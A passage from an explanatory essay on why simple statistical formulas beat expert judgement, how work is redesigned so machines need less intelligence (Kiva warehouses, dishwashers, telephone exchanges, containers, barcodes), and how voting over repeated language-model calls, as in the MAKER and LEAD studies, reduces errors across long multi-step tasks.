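$$r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e, \qquad r_{\text{expert}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here *Rₑ* is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, *G* is how closely the expert's formula agrees with that best formula, and *Rₛ* is how closely the expert keeps to their own formula. *C* measures whether the expert's departures from their formula pick up something real that the best formula misses. For the average psychologist, *Rₑ* was 0.46, *G* 0.68, *Rₛ* 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The copied formula therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Inconsistency lowers the psychologist's own score to 0.24, and the last term adds about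 0.05, which gives roughly the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The psychologists apparently saw something in the profiles that their formulas left out, but it improved their accuracy by less than their inconsistency reduced it.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than the typical copied formula, with a correlation of 0.35. Copying the average with a formula did not improve it, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But this method needs 29 psychologists to assess every patient, which increases the labour an employer might hope to save.

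Dawes then asked whether the weights copied from the experts were any good. He and a colleague tried 10,000 sets of random weights in each of several studies, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against the outcome. The table gives the correlations with the true outcome in four of those studies.

| What was predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
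|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, or better. Whatever the judges knew about the relative importance of the cues added little to knowing whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. The table is weaker evidence about professionals than it looks, because the judges in the second and third rows were graduate students. The figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students.

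### Why crude weights are good enough

Changing the weights usually changes the ranking less than one would expect. Suppose two cues, *X* and *Y*, are uncorrelated and on the same scale. One designer scores cases by *X* + 2*Y*, and another gets the weights backwards and uses 2*X* + *Y*. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and grades often do, the correlation is even higher.

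Fitted weights are also unreliable when there are few past cases, because they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes suggests that they need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before they beat equal weights on new cases. The results in the table fit this suggestion. Equal weights did slightly better on the Illinois data, which had 90 students and ten cues, or nine students per cue. Fitted weights did much better on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per cue.

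Recht gives a more general reason for the formulas' success, which is that Meehl's rules of comparison almost guarantee it. Suppose 30% of the prisoners with a certain set of cues reoffend. A forecaster who sees only these cues has no way to tell the prisoners apart, and so must give all of them the same probability *p*. A common way to score such forecasts is the average squared error, which in this group is

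$$0.3(1-p)^2 + 0.7p^2.$$

This is smallest when *p* is 0.3, the group's actual rate. An expert with the same information can therefore match but not beat a good table of past rates. Recht concludes that we should expect statistics to win when the scoring is statistical.

Recht's argument explains why a perfect table can't lose to an expert, but not why experts lose to formulas with equal or random weights, which are far from perfect. Goldberg's point about inconsistency still seems necessary to explain that. Recht's argument also depends on the future resembling the past. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years.

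### What people still supply

Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they found. In a study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that a clerk could have applied did predict survival from the features the same doctors had coded.

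The formula replaces only one part of the expert's work. Somebody still has to choose the cues, decide which way each one points, observe them in each case, and define the outcome. In Prony's terms, these people write the top line. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody has listed the possible answers in advance.

Coding has changed more than any other part of this work since Meehl's time. In 1986 he noted that computers could still barely recognise printed characters. Language models can now read medical records, but like the insurer's form reader, they fill in only the fields their designers chose, so the formula will omit any cue the designers didn't think of, however well the model reads.

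### The professor's broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he will stay home. The formula has no cue for broken legs, so it still gives him a 90% chance of going.

Meehl agreed that experts might notice such things, but he said we should count how often they are right when they say a case is different. Spotting real exceptions improves an expert's predictions only if the expert doesn't also see too many false ones. Suppose we follow the professor for 100 Fridays, and he has a broken leg on two of them. A rule that always predicts he will go to the cinema is right 90 times. An expert who overrides the rule only for the broken leg is right 92 times. But if the expert also overrides it on ten Fridays when the professor merely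 looks tired, and he goes anyway on nine of them, the expert's score falls to 84.

People may also judge a formula's mistakes more harshly than an expert's. Goldberg had found a formula for the psychosis question that just adds three of the test scores and subtracts two others. Its correlation with the diagnosis was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists. Dawes reports that a hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula and dropped it because it made obvious errors. The psychologists presumably made more errors, but less obvious ones.

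Dawes adds that exceptions can be unfair to other people. If a department admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score whose talents nobody looked for. This is a good reason to be careful with exceptions when people compete for places, but a much weaker one in the phone claim, where the insurer could have paid the customer without refusing anyone else.

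Meehl's reply is convincing for an employer who cares about average accuracy and can check the results. It shows that ignoring exceptions may lead to fewer mistakes than letting people look for them, but not that a formula can handle exceptions. It therefore supports the claim only for ordinary cases. The count he recommends is also possible only if somebody eventually finds out who was right. That is easy in Professor Glotz's case, but an insurer may never learn from its records that a refusal was unfair.

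### Measuring the wrong thing

Critics of the early studies complained that grades and faculty ratings were poor measures of what a graduate school should want. Dawes replied that in 25 years the critics had failed to show that experts do better at predicting something more important. This reply is weaker than his others, because the critics could hardly produce that evidence any faster than he could. Dawes himself says that a proper test of professional success would have to wait at least 20 years after the students finished their doctorates.

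A formula with equal weights can be built without measuring any outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would be more likely to stop an attacker. Opponents said that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet and arrived at three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. The winning bullet stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. Most of the progress came from separating what people wanted from what the bullets did, and very little came from the formula.

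When people cannot list everything they want from a decision, a more accurate formula may lead to worse decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies bail partly to avoid this problem. A judge passing sentence has to consider remorse, deterrence and retribution as well as the risk of another crime, so a formula that predicts that risk better than the judge would not necessarily sentence better. Bail in New York was simpler because the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court if released.

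Judges might still care about other things, such as racial equality or violent crime. The researchers checked both and found that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce missed court dates, the number of people in jail and racial disparities at the same time, and that violent crime would also fall.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Studying bail also raises a problem that the older studies mostly ignored. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows whether he would have missed one if the judge had released him. If judges jail people for good reasons that the records don't contain, such as how they behaved in the courtroom, then released defendants with similar records are a misleading basis for predicting what the jailed ones would have done.

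Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 758,027 New York defendants from 2008 to 2013, and judges had released about 74% of them. The researchers trained a program on part of the data to predict missed court dates and tested it on cases left out of the training data. The program was more complicated than Dawes's formula, since it combined many decision trees, but an ordinary regression also did better than the judges. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants the program ranked riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

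This could mean that the judges were tolerant of risk rather than bad at assessing it. To find out, the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones, who see similar defendants because the choice of judge depends largely on who is working that day. If a stricter judge ranks people correctly, the additional people she jails should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release. The slightly stricter judges could have taken all their additional jailings from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The comparison doesn't require knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because it concerns only people whom lenient judges released.

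The total benefit is harder to estimate because the program would also release some people whom judges jailed, and the records can't show whether those people would have missed court. The researchers estimated these outcomes from similar defendants who had been released, and checked how much the results would change if the judges had known something important that wasn't in the records. In the published simulation, the program could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. These estimates assume that judges follow the ranking exactly, but the researchers expected such a program only to advise judges, who might not follow it.

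They also repeated Goldberg's experiment on a much larger scale. They trained a second program to predict whether a judge would release a given defendant, then released defendants in order, starting with those the judge was most likely to release. The program did much better than the judges. The judges could see the defendant's face, clothes and manner, which the program could not, and on balance this seems to have made their decisions worse. Some judges must have noticed unusual facts that justified departing from the program's prediction, but evidently not often enough to make up for the times they were misled.

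Kleinberg and colleagues think the missing outcomes make it hard to know how far to trust the older psychological studies. For example, the comparison using the Oregon admissions data included only admitted students. The committee therefore got no credit for any hopeless applicants it had turned away, and the students it let in probably differed less in its ratings than the applicants as a whole. Both effects could make the committee look worse than it was. Goldberg's study is safer in this respect because every patient had a diagnosis. But it included only patients whose doctors had considered them clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so it left out the people for whom a psychologist's judgement might have mattered most.

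## Redesigning work so that machines need less intelligence

The doctors in Dawes's Hodgkin's example could code the features of a biopsy, but they probably couldn't have written instructions for a clerk to do the same. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. Studying the theory of the motor car, for instance, doesn't teach someone to drive. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist Autor (2014) names this paradox after Polanyi and explains why it held back automation. A conventional program is a list of instructions, so a programmer has to understand every step of the work before a computer can do it.

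Autor gives the example of recognising a chair. A programmer might define a chair as having legs, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no back. If the programmer makes the back optional, the program will also accept tables. Any schoolchild can tell a chair from a table, but nobody can explain exactly how.

Engineers have two ways around the problem. With machine learning, they give the computer many labelled pictures of chairs, from which it infers the rule statistically. With what Autor calls *environmental control*, they change the surroundings so that the machine doesn't need the rule. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where the production line is arranged around them, but repair companies send technicians, who have to remove the broken windscreen and prepare the frame before fitting a new one. Cars also depend on environmental control, since they need smooth, hard surfaces,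 which are rare in nature. Roads, car parks and similar surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the United States, an area roughly the size of Ohio.

In 2014 Autor found the results of machine learning inconsistent, and that assessment is out of date. Models can now read a driver's account of an accident, which no list of rules could do well. But environmental control is still often cheaper, and it needs no intelligence in the machine.

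### The Kiva warehouse

Autor's main example is the warehouse system of Kiva, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. In an ordinary warehouse for online orders, people called pickers hurried and climbed among the shelves to find each item, then boxed and labelled it. They had to recognise thousands of different products and grasp each without breaking it, which no robot could do at a reasonable cost in 2014. Kiva divided the work differently:

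1. When goods arrive, a dispatch program sends robots to bring empty shelves to the loading area.
2. A person puts the goods on the shelves, in the exact places the program specifies.
3. The robots carry the shelves back into the warehouse. The program decides where each one should stand, based on expected demand.
4. When a customer orders something, a robot drives under the right shelf, lifts it slightly off the floor, and takes it to the packing area.
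5. A laser pointer shows a person which item to take. The person packs it, sticks on a label, and drops the parcel into a chute.
6. The robot returns the shelf, possibly to a different place.

Kiva's robots only move identical racks across a level floor. People still handle the goods and do everything else that requires hands and eyes, but they no longer have to walk to the shelves, search them, or remember where anything is. Kiva automated much of the picker's day without building a machine that could do the hardest part of the job.

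Autor concludes from examples like this that machines remain far less adaptable than people. A reply published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, objects that a system can replace workers without resembling them. For example, a swarm of spraying drones controlled by a distant computer could paint a house without using a ladder or brush. The reply adds that engineers can combine Autor's two methods by simplifying the surroundings and then training machines on data from them. This seems right, because in a Kiva warehouse items are picked at fixed stations and the program already has a record of which item is on which part of the shelf, so picking would be much easier for a robot arm there than among ordinary shelves.

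Engineers made detailed maps of every road, signal and sign for Google's self-driving car of 2014, and the car compared these maps with what its sensors detected. If the two did not match, perhaps because a police officer was directing traffic where the map showed a traffic light, the car signalled the person inside to take over. Autor compares the car to a train on invisible tracks. Driverless taxis now operate without a person at the wheel, so his example is better evidence of the limits of one early car than of the limits of combining maps with sensors.

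### Washing dishes without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes the same idea more broadly. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013) uses *enveloping* to mean adapting surroundings to machines. His favourite example is the dishwasher. Like Grace's toaster, it needs no flexibility, because engineers built a waterproof box in which a simple machine can clean the plates.

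Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, explains why redesigning work helps by separating difficulty from complexity. A difficult task takes a lot of skill, and a complex task takes a lot of computation. Tying shoelaces is difficult but simple, whereas chess is easy to learn but very complex. Machines are good at complex tasks but bad at difficult ones, so Floridi expects designers to succeed by turning difficult tasks into complex ones. In 2017 the head of Adidas complained that no machine could put the lace into a shoe. Nike had already launched a shoe that tightens itself with a sensor, a motor and a cable, which made tying laces unnecessary.

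Floridi makes a similar prediction about ironing. A team in Madrid built TEO, an 80-kilogram android that can iron a shirt if someone puts it on the board. He expects homes to have boxes that take in wrinkled clothes and return ironed ones, rather than robots like TEO. But he doesn't think enveloping will work everywhere. An airport could have a driverless shuttle long before his village has a driverless school bus, because the bus has to cope with snow and country roads that may have no signal.

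The dishwasher also depends on people. Somebody scrapes the plates, loads the racks and keeps the wooden bowls out, and manufacturers make crockery that can survive the heat. Floridi asks whether technology will force people to adjust to it because that is the only way to make things work. Dishwasher owners adjust willingly, since loading the machine is less work than washing up. People who have to use a system that someone else chose may not benefit as much.

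### Does AI act without intelligence?

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applies the same idea to ChatGPT. He argues that people have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything. In an interview with Public Seminar, he points out that a visitor who sees washed dishes can't tell whether Floridi or a dishwasher cleaned them, so the result doesn't show how the work was done.

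Clean dishes don't show whether whatever washed them was intelligent. We know that a dishwasher understands nothing because we know how it works, and because it will wash a wooden bowl until the bowl cracks. Language models are harder to classify. Floridi's evidence included ChatGPT's failure to identify the only daughter of Laura's mother, which is poor evidence about the models of 2026. Striano adds in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether such systems are intelligent probably depends on how one defines intelligence. Floridi's claim is therefore much better supported for dishwashers and lookup tables than for general models.

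Van Lier makes the most direct criticism in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, accepting that a language model can generate text without understanding it, but arguing that a person has to choose the prompt, recognise whether the answer makes sense, and correct it. The model and its user therefore act successfully together, and the user is intelligent. Floridi's own essay supports this, since he says students should learn to write good prompts and check the results. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, similarly holds that the agency is spread through the whole system and does not belong to ChatGPT alone.

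Van Lier also thinks Floridi uses the word "agent" too loosely. In an earlier paper, Floridi and a co-author defined an agent so broadly that an earthquake would count. The objection is weaker against the 2023 essay, in which Floridi distinguishes ChatGPT from a sea wave because a wave can't learn to do anything different.

The criticism about users is right for someone who asks a chatbot for an essay and then edits it, but it is weaker for a component in a workflow, because people can supply intelligence when they build the component without having to think about every case it handles. Suppose an insurer's programmer spends a day writing and testing the form reader's instruction, and the form reader then processes 10,000 claims. If a person spends one minute checking each result, someone still has to think about every claim, and the checking takes about 167 hours. If nobody checks, the only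 human thought on the insurer's side is the programmer's day of work, which is less than three seconds per claim.

Van Lier's criticism therefore applies fully to Allianz's Australian system, where a person makes every payment decision. It applies much less to the pet claims that Allianz settles automatically, because people did the thinking for those in advance. An employer who wants to save labour will care mostly about this difference, but the earlier thinking matters just as much for working out who is responsible for a bad decision. Timaite and Castelle (2025) warn in *Agents Without Agency* that calling models agents can shift blame from companies to the models.

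### Telephones, containers and barcodes

Van Lier looks for the missing intelligence in the machine's user. In many older cases of automation, people outside the company took on some of the work without being asked to think of it as work.

Before automatic telephone exchanges, a caller told an operator which number to connect. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes the skill this took. At busy times a big-city operator completed several hundred calls an hour while watching for new ones and clearing old connections, and she needed months of practice to do it. In the early decades she also knew her 50 to 100 customers by name. If someone didn't answer, she tried to find them around town or took a message. In an emergency, a customer only had to lift the handset and she would send for the police or a doctor.

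The first commercial automatic telephone exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. It reduced the caller's request to a number, which the caller now had to dial. Managers of the Bell companies, which dominated the industry, disliked this because it gave customers work that operators used to do. They also thought that no machine could match the operators' flexibility. Independent companies replied that automatic calls were cheaper and more private, and avoided operators' mistakes.

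*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T, which owned the Bell companies, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and did not finish converting to dial until 1978. Part of the reason was economic, but the company had also built its equipment, prices, billing and customer relations around operators, so it could not automate connecting calls without changing many other tasks.

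At first, rising demand for calls increased the number of operators, from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in the middle of the century. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Baker suggested that no machine in the foreseeable future could handle all the kinds of calls operators still dealt with, such as conference calls and directory enquiries. Twenty years later only 40,000 operators were left. Some of their old services came back as separate products, such as answering machines. Mobile phones made it unnecessary to search the town for someone, because people carry their phones with them.

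Before shipping containers changed who packs the cargo, dockworkers loaded ships with loose goods and had to fit sacks, barrels and crates into the hold so that they wouldn't shift at sea. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. International Longshoremen Association* (1980) describes containers as large, reusable metal boxes that move between truck and ship unopened. One container could hold more than 30,000 pounds of cargo, according to an appeals court judgment published by Justia. A crane driver can load a container without knowing what is inside.

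Someone still had to pack the container, but could now do it far from the pier. The dockworkers' union tried to get this work back. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *National Labor Relations Board v. ILA* (1980) explains the rule the union won after a strike in 1968–69. If anyone other than the cargo owner's employees had packed a container within 50 miles of the port, union members had to be offered the chance to unpack and repack it at the pier. Otherwise, $1,000 had to be paid into a fund for surplus dockworkers. Repacking a full container does nothing for the cargo, but the rule is good evidence that much of the dockworkers' job had moved inland. The new service also suited some senders less well, since goods too large for a container had to travel some other way.

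Barcodes reduced the skill needed for shop work but left customers with more to do. Before barcodes, shop staff put a price on every item, and cashiers read the prices and keyed them in. According to *A Report on the Accuracy of Checkout Scanners*, scanners saved shops the labour of marking prices and gave customers faster checkouts and more detailed receipts. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that suppliers also had to change their packaging, and shops had to buy new computer systems and teach their customers.

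Shoppers could no longer read the price on the tin itself, so they had to find the right shelf label, remember the price, and compare it with the receipt. The Los Angeles Times' *Stores Find It Expensive to Make Public Guess at Prices* reports that when the Federal Trade Commission checked 17,000 items in 294 stores, 4.82% scanned at the wrong price, either too high or too low. A shopper who didn't remember the shelf price had no easy way to notice an error.

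Some American states required shops to keep price tags on individual items. *When Little Things Mean a Lot* compares supermarkets in and around New York and finds that items cost about 20 to 25 cents more in shops under such a law. On a trolley of 40 items, that is $8 to $10. Many shoppers would probably give up the tags to save that much, but they don't always get what they were promised in exchange. Massachusetts relaxed its law in 2012, letting shops replace the tags with scanners in the aisles. *Retailers Found Skirting New Pricing/Scanner Law*, a Consumer World survey, reports that shops quickly removed the tags but that many of the scanners didn't always work.

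### A test for reproduced and replaced tasks

In each of these cases, the company could truthfully say that a machine now did what its workers used to do. An evaluator can check such a claim by giving the new system a random sample of the requests that people brought to the old workers, in their original form, without letting customers or anyone else do more than before. The share of requests that end at least as well as before is the share of the task that the system reproduces. For the rest, the evaluator can record what people would have to do to get the old result, and which results they can't get at all. The company has replaced that part of the task with a different one, which may well be cheaper.

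An automatic telephone exchange fails this test if callers speak their requests, as they did to human operators, because it can't process speech. If callers may dial instead, it handles nearly all requests for a number, but it still can't track down a doctor who isn't at home. The Kiva warehouse as a whole reproduces the old service, since a customer sends the same order and receives the same parcel. The robots alone would fail because they need people to put items on the shelves and take them off.

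The sample has to come from before the change, because once people have learned to dial, they stop asking the exchange to find the doctor, and its records then make it look as if it handles almost everything they want. A system that fails the test can still be good, as the price of groceries shows, but like the smart meter, it is poor evidence that a machine can do the old job.

The car insurer could redesign its workflow in this way by replacing the form reader with an online form. The driver would choose 15 August from a calendar and "collision" from a list, then type in $37,000. The insurer would no longer need a language model, and the payment would still be $17,500. But the driver would now be doing the form reader's job, and he would have nowhere to mention the concrete dividers. A suspicious claims handler could at least have read his story in the original message.

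## How errors build up across steps, and how voting corrects them

An online form makes a step easier for a machine, but even a machine that is almost always right at an easy step sometimes makes a mistake, and each step in a workflow is another chance for one. Suppose each of the five components in the insurance example returns the right result for 99% of claims, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five are right about a given claim is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so about one claim in 20 has an error in at least one step.

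If *s* steps each succeed independently with probability *p*, the whole workflow succeeds with probability

$$P = p^s.$$

| Chance that a step is right | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a workflow run about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Over 1,000 steps, a workflow with 99% accuracy per step almost never finishes without a mistake, while one with 99.9% accuracy does so more than a third of the time. These two accuracies look nearly the same in a test of single questions. In *InsClaimBench*, the best model scores 95% on single rule judgements and 37% on whole claims, which is about what the formula gives for 19 or 20 independent judgements.

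The formula applies when steps fail independently and any mistake spoils the result. Real workflows can do better, because some mistakes don't matter (a misspelt street name rarely changes a payment) and people catch others, as Prony's calculators did at the end of each stretch of the table. Workflows can also be harder to fix than the formula implies, because later steps can work correctly on a wrong input. If the form reader gets the date of the accident wrong, the policy lookup may correctly report that the policy was not in force on that date, and the payment rule will correctly refuse the claim. Economists use the same multiplication to explain how one poor step can ruin an otherwise good product.

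### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The designers of early computers had this problem with their hardware. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a large machine could be reliable if every part sometimes failed. One remedy is to do each calculation several times and take the majority answer. Claude Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, explains that the part that counts the votes is unreliable too, so the machine needs several counts and a vote on those counts, and so on.

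Von Neumann's lectures, published in 1956, showed that the regress need not be fatal. He starts with a network of parts whose output is wrong with probability *η*. He builds three copies, gives them the same input, and sends their outputs to a part that returns whatever at least two of them agree on. This vote counter itself fails with probability *ε*. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3*η*² − 2*η*³. The final output is wrong if the copies mislead a working counter, or if the copies are right and the counter fails. Together these give

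$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

Suppose the original network is wrong 5% of the time and a vote counter fails 0.5% of the time. Three copies and a vote bring the error down to 1.2%. Three copies of that larger network, with another vote, bring it down to 0.54%. Further rounds hardly help, because the output can't be more reliable than the last vote counter.

If the counters fail more than one time in six, each round makes the output worse, until it is no better than a coin toss. This limit assumes that a counter's three inputs ought to agree, which isn't true of every part in a real network. Von Neumann's full proof therefore requires each part to fail less than 0.73% of the time, though he said this figure had no absolute significance and further triplication could relax it. Mathematicians have since found exact limits for *formulas*, which are circuits where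 each part sends its output to only one other part. For parts with three inputs, the limit is exactly one in six, a result Unger (2007) credits to Hajek and Weller. In *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, Unger proves that the limit for parts with two inputs is about 8.9%.

With this method, each additional layer of the original network roughly triples the number of parts, so a network 20 layers deep would need about 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion. Von Neumann called this impractical and offered a second method, which replaces every wire with a bundle of wires and takes the signal on most of them as the bundle's value. In Shannon's example, using 60,000 times as many parts reduces the error rate from one in 200 to one in 10²⁰. At that rate, a machine as large and fast as a brain would make about one error in a hundred years.

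Both methods rely on the copies failing independently. In the bundles, several wires may branch from the same part and so carry the same mistake. Von Neumann added a stage that shuffles the wires so that those reaching each vote counter come from different parts. Shuffling helps against faults that strike parts at random, but it would not help if every part had the same design fault.

### A million steps without an error

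A language model is also an unreliable part, as a simple puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi shows. The player moves a pile of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, this takes at least 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves. In 2025, leading models asked to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks increased.

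Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes at least three separate calls to a language model for every move:

1. A program sends the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results from it.
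3. The program discards the answer if it is too long or in the wrong format. Otherwise, the answer counts as one vote.
4. The program repeats the request until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
5. It records the winning move and sends the winning position to the model as the start of the next step.

No call needs a count of the earlier moves. An ordinary loop of code coordinates the calls, so MAKER has little in common with experiments in which several models exchange messages about how to divide the work.

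Every prompt contains the same two-sentence strategy. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, the next move takes it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place. With two disks, the smaller moves to the second peg, the larger moves to the third, and the smaller moves on top of it. This strategy solves the puzzle for any even number of disks.

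Like Prony's clerks, the model therefore never had to work out the method. Meyerson and colleagues supplied it because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. They note that models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies it. They also concede that a program could solve the puzzle directly, so the experiment is interesting only for what it shows about the model's reliability.

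Discarding suspect answers in the third stage makes voting more reliable. In one very long answer, the model thought it could move a disk that was lying under another. It found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and then repeated itself until it ran out of space. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The researchers set the limit at 750 tokens. They also stopped repairing badly formatted answers, since a model that got the format wrong had often become confused earlier. So few answers were overlong that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But stricter discarding left fewer steps where the first two votes were both wrong, which can lead voting to choose the wrong answer.

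### Why a lead of three votes was enough

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and that all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for the vote. Consider a run of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, for example right, wrong, right, right for a lead of two. Its probability is *p*³(1 − *p*). Now swap every vote. The mirror image ends with the wrong answer two ahead and has probability *p*(1 − *p*)³. The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))² times as likely as the second. The same is true of every such pair, with *k* in place of 2, so the right answer wins a step with probability

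$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With *p* = 0.999, which is close to the accuracy of the short answers, the formula gives these results for the puzzle with 20 disks:

| Lead needed to win (*k*) | Expected wrong steps in 1,048,575 | Chance of no wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,049 | practically zero (about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶) |
| 2 | about 1 | 35% |
| 3 | about 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each additional vote in the lead makes a wrong result about a thousand times rarer, so a job a thousand times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, a lead of three is enough for a million steps, four for a billion and five for a trillion. The required lead, *k*, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*. Since the program collects roughly *k* votes at each step, the total number of votes grows as *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

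A less accurate model can also succeed, but it needs more votes. At *p* = 0.6, the winning answer would need a lead of 42 votes, and because wrong votes cancel right ones, reaching that lead would take about 210 votes per step. The whole puzzle would then take about 220 million calls, compared with just over three million at *p* = 0.999.

Voting would be impractical if the model wrote many steps of the solution at once. With 5,000 moves in each answer and *p* = 0.999, only about one answer in 150 would be entirely right, so the program would have to generate many answers before a few matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call. Dividing the task into single steps makes the answers short enough to compare.

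The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, because its price and accuracy made it the cheapest choice among the commercial models tested. Its accuracy had been estimated beforehand on a random sample of steps. In two runs on 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong both times. With *k* = 3, MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only the first three votes.

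Step 10,241 needed 18. The smallest disk had just moved, so the only legal move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In many of its answers, the model seems to have read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end. It took disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these answers wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the program counted them as two different candidates. This split was lucky, because the misreading would have had more votes if the model had always written the result the same way. Both versions put a larger disk on a smaller one, but the program checked only that each of the 20 disks appeared once.

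### When voting confirms the mistake

A *systematic error* is a mistake that a component makes every time it meets the same case, so repeating the work does not expose it. For example, a wrong top line would have caused the same errors in both copies of Prony's tables. A mistake that a model makes six times in ten is less regular, but voting does not correct it either. If the probability of a right answer is *p* = 0.4, the right answer wins 40% of the time with a single vote, 23% when the winner must lead by three votes, and under 2% when it must lead by ten.

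One such step can outweigh the benefits of voting everywhere else. Suppose a job has 195 steps, and the model is right 40% of the time on one of them and 99.99% of the time on each of the others. Its average accuracy is 99.7%, and without voting it finishes without a mistake 39% of the time. If it votes at every step until one answer leads by three, the easy steps become almost perfect, but the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to 23%.

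*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a similar result for another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with *n* red pieces and *n* blue pieces in a line, with one empty square between the two colours. The player must make the colours swap sides. Red pieces move only right and blue pieces only left, by sliding into the empty square or jumping over one piece of the other colour into it. With one piece on each side, red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again. In general the puzzle takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for *n* = 13. As in MAKER, the models received a winning strategy in the prompt and wrote one move and the resulting position at a time.

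Most steps had almost no errors, but a few were wrong more than half the time. When the models made an error, they had usually chosen the right move but copied out the board incorrectly. When a move added a red piece to a long row of red pieces, OpenAI's model o4-mini tended to write one red piece too few. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. The models repeated these errors at the same places.

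The table compares LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's method, with single-step voting that requires a three-vote lead. It shows the percentage of attempts that solved the whole puzzle.

| Model and method | *n* = 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, voting | 76 | 16 | 0 | | | | |
| o4-mini, LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 | | | | |
| GPT-5.2, voting | | | 20 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
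| GPT-5.2, LEAD | | | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Qwen3, voting | | | | 100 | 94 | 0 | |
| Qwen3, LEAD | | | | 84 | 96 | 60 | |

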